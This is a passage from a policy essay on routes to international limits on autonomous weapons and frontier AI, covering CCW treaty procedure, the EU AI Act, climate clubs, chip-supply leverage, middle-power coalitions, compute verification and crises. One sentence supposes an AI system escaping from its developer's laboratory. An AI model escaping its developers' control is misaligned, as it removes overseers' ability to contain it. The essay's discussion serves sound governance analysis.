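A government has little reason to leave a treaty that does not limit what it does, so the withdrawals suggest that the mine ban did restrain its members. They also suggest that some members will give up a weapon only while they feel safe without it. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in both treaties, so a dangerous neighbour does not make leaving inevitable.

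### Whether supporters of a treaty will leave the CCW

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons may be able to get around the convention's consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 any party can propose a new protocol to the UN secretary-general, who then asks all the parties for their views. If 65 or more agree, he must convene a negotiating conference, which is also open to states outside the convention. Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of treaty negotiations, which appears to be enough. However, Article 8 also requires states to adopt such a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which was adopted by consensus in 1980, so Russia could claim a right to object at that conference as well.

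The General Assembly is a safer choice for a majority because it can adopt a treaty by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. A group of governments could also hold its own conference, as Canada and Norway did.

Human Rights Watch called for this in 2021, saying that countries needed "a different avenue" and proposing an independent process, but governments stayed in the CCW for another five years. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) records that 42 of them declared in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW". In October 2026 the seven leading supporters still asked for 25 days of CCW talks in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold,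 2026). Peru's ambassador then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, as reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

On the conference's last night, the majority gave up a great deal to keep Russia and the United States in the process. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposed "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". That presumption was then removed. The word "negotiate" was still in the text at about two in the morning but was gone by half past three. Russia's chief delegate had reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

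Løvold, who works for the campaign group Lex International, concludes that serious governments must now go elsewhere. Max Tegmark made the same appeal in Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, but Antena 3 reported that, according to diplomats involved in the talks, the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept, unlike the Russians. Governments that believe this have a reason to stay in the talks, because they may hope to win over Washington. Tariq Rauf, the former nuclear verification official, told Deen that a separate process depends on whether the 2027 and 2028 talks produce meaningful results and, if they don't, whether the majority is willing to move.

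Governments are therefore unlikely to agree a treaty outside the CCW before 2028. They may hold preparatory meetings, and they would have a much stronger case for negotiating elsewhere if Russia objected again in 2028.

A binding treaty on autonomous weapons would start with less support among military powers than the mine ban had. Britain, France and Germany all signed the mine ban in 1997, but according to reports from Geneva, they preferred a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Many generals could also do without mines, which were an old weapon, while armies expect autonomy to become more useful. Violations could be harder to prove too, because a mine in the ground is evidence that someone laid it, but wreckage may not show whether a drone or its pilot chose the target.

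The comparison with landmines is closest for autonomous weapons that attack people. Like a mine, such a weapon strikes whoever meets its trigger conditions, without anyone deciding to attack that particular person. A ban on these weapons alone might attract some of the governments that would refuse a general treaty. It could stop members from buying or selling the weapons and give banks and engineers a reason to avoid them. It would do very little about frontier AI, and a treaty on frontier AI among countries that train no frontier models would restrain almost nobody.

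### The European Union's market

Lawmakers in a large market can impose rules on foreign companies without asking those companies' governments. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the main EU institutions. A company that wants European customers must meet European standards, and applying them everywhere is often cheaper than making two versions of its product.

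The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations pose a systemic risk. Developers of these models must test for dangers, reduce them, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover and can order it to withdraw a model from the market. California's law caps fines at a million dollars per violation.

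The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, so it is too early to tell how the Commission will treat a leading American company. Most of the evidence so far concerns voluntary cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing may not have changed much at Anthropic, which had published its own safety policy in 2023. The EU has also postponed the act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants.

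The EU AI Act has two large gaps. Csernatoni (2024) points out in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* that it explicitly excludes military AI, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons. It also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so it may not cover a developer that trains a dangerous system and uses it only inside its own laboratory.

Companies and governments can also resist European rules. In 2024 Meta said it would keep a new model out of the EU because it found European regulators unpredictable. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Europe can make its rules harder to refuse only if it is prepared to accept American retaliation.

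### Climate clubs as a model

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus modelled how tariffs could press countries to join a climate agreement. His model divides the world into 15 regions, and each joins the club only if membership leaves it better off. Members charge at least an agreed price for carbon and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. A small tariff can sustain a large coalition that makes substantial cuts if the carbon price is moderate. At the highest carbon price he tested, even a 10 per cent tariff left many regions outside.

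The tariff only has to hurt a non-member more than joining would, even if that is less than the damage the non-member does. The club therefore works best when members have to give up little. Limits on frontier AI might require them to give up a great deal, since a government that expects a decisive military advantage would accept a very high tariff to get it.

The EU has tried a narrower version. Since January 2026 it has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other goods, with a deduction for any carbon price already paid abroad. Turkey, which sells much of its steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up a carbon market, partly because of the coming charge. Outsiders can evidently change a trading partner's interests this way. But Turkey depends on Europe far more than the United States does, and Washington has shown in the shipping talks that it can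 threaten a coalition's members one at a time.

A club of states could admit only AI models whose developers accept inspection. Meta earns nearly a quarter of its revenue in Europe, so exclusion from that market would hurt it. But the members' hospitals, banks and armies would also lose access to the best systems, and the first government to drop the rule would regain access.

### Chip suppliers and their patron

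The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, materials, memory and finished chips that American AI companies cannot quickly replace. In theory, they could refuse to supply these unless limits on AI were accepted.

Past attempts to use a position in the chip supply chain are discouraging. In 2019, during a quarrel over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea developed other sources rather than give way, and Japan restored normal trade in 2023. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months.

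Neither case required a country to confront its military protector, which would be harder. Taiwan needs American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, and Japan and South Korea host American troops. The Dutch company ASML also depends on the United States, because its most advanced machines use light sources it makes in San Diego. If ASML stopped supplying those machines, factories in Taiwan and South Korea would be affected first, while the chips already in American data centres would keep running.

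An open embargo against Washington is therefore hard to imagine. Quieter bargaining is more plausible. The suppliers already help enforce American export controls on China, and in return they could ask for a small concession, such as a place in the channel for warnings about AI incidents.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together or let the great powers decide for them. That September, some 20 countries and the European Union acted together on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, warns of serious risks to safety and security. Alexander Stubb of Finland and Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway started the call, and the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa were among those who joined.

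The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds. The text does not define those thresholds and is not binding. It also does not call for a slowdown, The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes, although several AI executives had done so that month. The United States and China did not sign, and Hindustan Times lists Britain and France as absent too.

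Finland left the mine ban, which restricted its own army, eight months before its president's initiative called for restrictions on companies elsewhere. Both decisions may be sensible, but American officials could reasonably say that the signatories are proposing limits that would place little burden on them.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which a coalition restricts trade with countries that pursue superintelligence and grows until the superpowers find it better to join. The plan has the same logic as a climate club and the same weakness, because the founding members would bear the cost of the restrictions before the coalition was large enough to impose much cost on the countries it targets.

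Sceptics doubt that middle powers want to confront the powers that can refuse AI governance. Wilkinson and colleagues found that middle powers worry about losing access to AI, and Csernatoni described earlier coalitions on military AI as centred on watered-down or abstract norms.

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, suggests a less confrontational role for countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India, which she calls "technological swing states" because they have technical skill and ties to both the United States and China. Advanced AI systems are opaque even to their makers, so governments have to judge safety through audits and certificates rather than explanations of how a model works. This gives influence to whoever runs a certification system that others trust. When the United States and China cannot credibly check each other, a third country could do the checking. Tran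 accepts that staying unaligned is getting harder. A certifier that bought its chips from one side and sold its exports to the other would have to persuade both that it was neutral.

### What inspectors could check about AI

Verification can make an agreement easier to accept for a power that would restrain itself if its rival did, but it does not make a power want restraint. Researchers have proposed many verification methods but tested few of them.

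Large data centres are the easiest to check. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and few companies make the chips inside, so inspectors could start from sales records. They would then need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

1. Each chip regularly saves a digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
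2. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect the fingerprints.
3. The developer provides a record of the training run that is supposed to have produced them.
4. Inspectors repeat short stretches of that run on computers both sides trust, and see whether the fingerprints match.

Random sampling makes chip inspection manageable. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1 per cent of its chips for a banned run. A random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of including at least one of them, whether the developer owned 100,000 chips or a million. But the sample must be drawn from all the developer's chips, so this method would not reveal a hidden data centre.

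*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND report (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. Anyone cheating would have to get past all the layers at once. The report concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

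Distrust of foreign chips is another problem. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip it had designed for China. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. If China worries about hidden functions in ordinary American chips, it is unlikely to accept American chips with official monitoring functions, and the United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips.

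Any limit based on computing power also weakens with time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a banned system's performance two years later with an eighth of the computation. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and watching ever smaller data centres. A limit on the first training run also would not cover later improvements, which developers can make by training a finished model further or letting it compute for longer on each question.

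States without a veto have done useful work of this kind before. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to study how countries could share earthquake data to detect nuclear tests. The group worked for two decades, most of that time with no comprehensive ban in sight, and held its first worldwide trial in 1984. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network grew out of the group's work. From 2007, Britain and Norway practised checking the dismantling of a mock nuclear warhead. Their engineers built a detector that showed whether a container held the right material without revealing the measurements to inspectors. This eased, on a small scale, the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

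Finland, Norway or Singapore could pay for similar trials on AI chips now, without permission from the United States or China. If the equipment worked, those two countries would have one less excuse for refusing.

### Crises that produced rules and crises that did not

The ban on blinding lasers and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted powerful states' options or secured their cooperation without a disaster. Chatham House expects rapid progress on AI governance only after a crisis, which is too strong as a general rule. Two nuclear accidents show more precisely what a crisis can do, because they involved the same technology and the same UN agency.

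After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet authorities said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted two binding conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. One required governments to warn others of an accident whose radiation might cross a border, and the other organised emergency help. Negotiators worked quickly partly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident.

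The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 received the same rating on the international severity scale as Chernobyl. Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require countries to improve existing reactors, as well as new ones, to prevent long-term contamination. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed the amendment. In February 2015 the parties dropped it and adopted a non-binding declaration.

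Much of the difference comes from how much the two sets of rules required. Giving a warning takes a phone call and some embarrassment. Rebuilding old reactors costs billions, and the United States had about a hundred of them. Chernobyl's fallout had also reached many European countries, while most of Fukushima's fell in Japan or the Pacific. A crisis seems to help most with rules that require little of the countries that have the technology. The events of 2026 fit this pattern so far. After the AI attacks of the summer, the United States and China agreed on a channel for warnings but did not agree to limit anything they build.

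A crisis can also speed up a race. In September 1949 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. A committee of scientific advisers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer recommended against building the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, but three months later President Harry Truman ordered work on it to continue. Americans were alarmed by a rival's success, so building more weapons looked like the answer.

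The cause of an AI crisis would matter as much as its size. If an American system escaped from an American laboratory, American officials would have a reason to control their own developers. If a Chinese system attacked American power stations, or American officials believed that it had, they would probably demand faster AI development at home. Officials may not know in the first hours which of these has happened.

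Smaller states can prepare for a crisis, though they cannot choose it and it would be wrong to hope for one. They can have a treaty text ready, as the International Atomic Energy Agency did in 1986, and they can help establish quickly who was responsible. Independent investigators with good access to the evidence would make it harder for one power to blame its own accident on another.

### Which routes change a holder's calculation most directly

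The routes act on different parts of the choice that a holder faces. In the table, the most direct comes first.

| Route | What it changes for the holder | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and market access | The payoff from refusing | The holder can retaliate, and members can break ranks |
| A crisis | The holder's estimate of the harm | Nobody controls its timing, and it may increase the fear of a rival |
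| Verification | The holder's confidence that its rival will comply | It does not affect a holder that would build anyway |
| A treaty without the holders | What allies, customers, banks and soldiers think of the weapon | It works slowly, and members may leave when they feel threatened |

Penalties for refusing come first because they work even on a leader who has not changed his mind about the danger. A crisis also changes a leader's calculation, but only through how he interprets it. The order is almost reversed for states without a veto that want to start soon. A willing majority could open treaty talks on autonomous weapons next year, and a single rich country could fund trials of monitoring equipment. Penalizing the United States for refusing limits on frontier AI would require most of its large trading partners to act together, and none has yet offered to go first.

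The routes also depend on each other. A trade penalty needs a standard for what a country must do to avoid it, and a treaty among willing states could set one. A moderate penalty works only on a leader that trusts its rival, so a coalition that imposed one without offering a way to check compliance might bear the full economic cost of a trade war without stopping either power from building.
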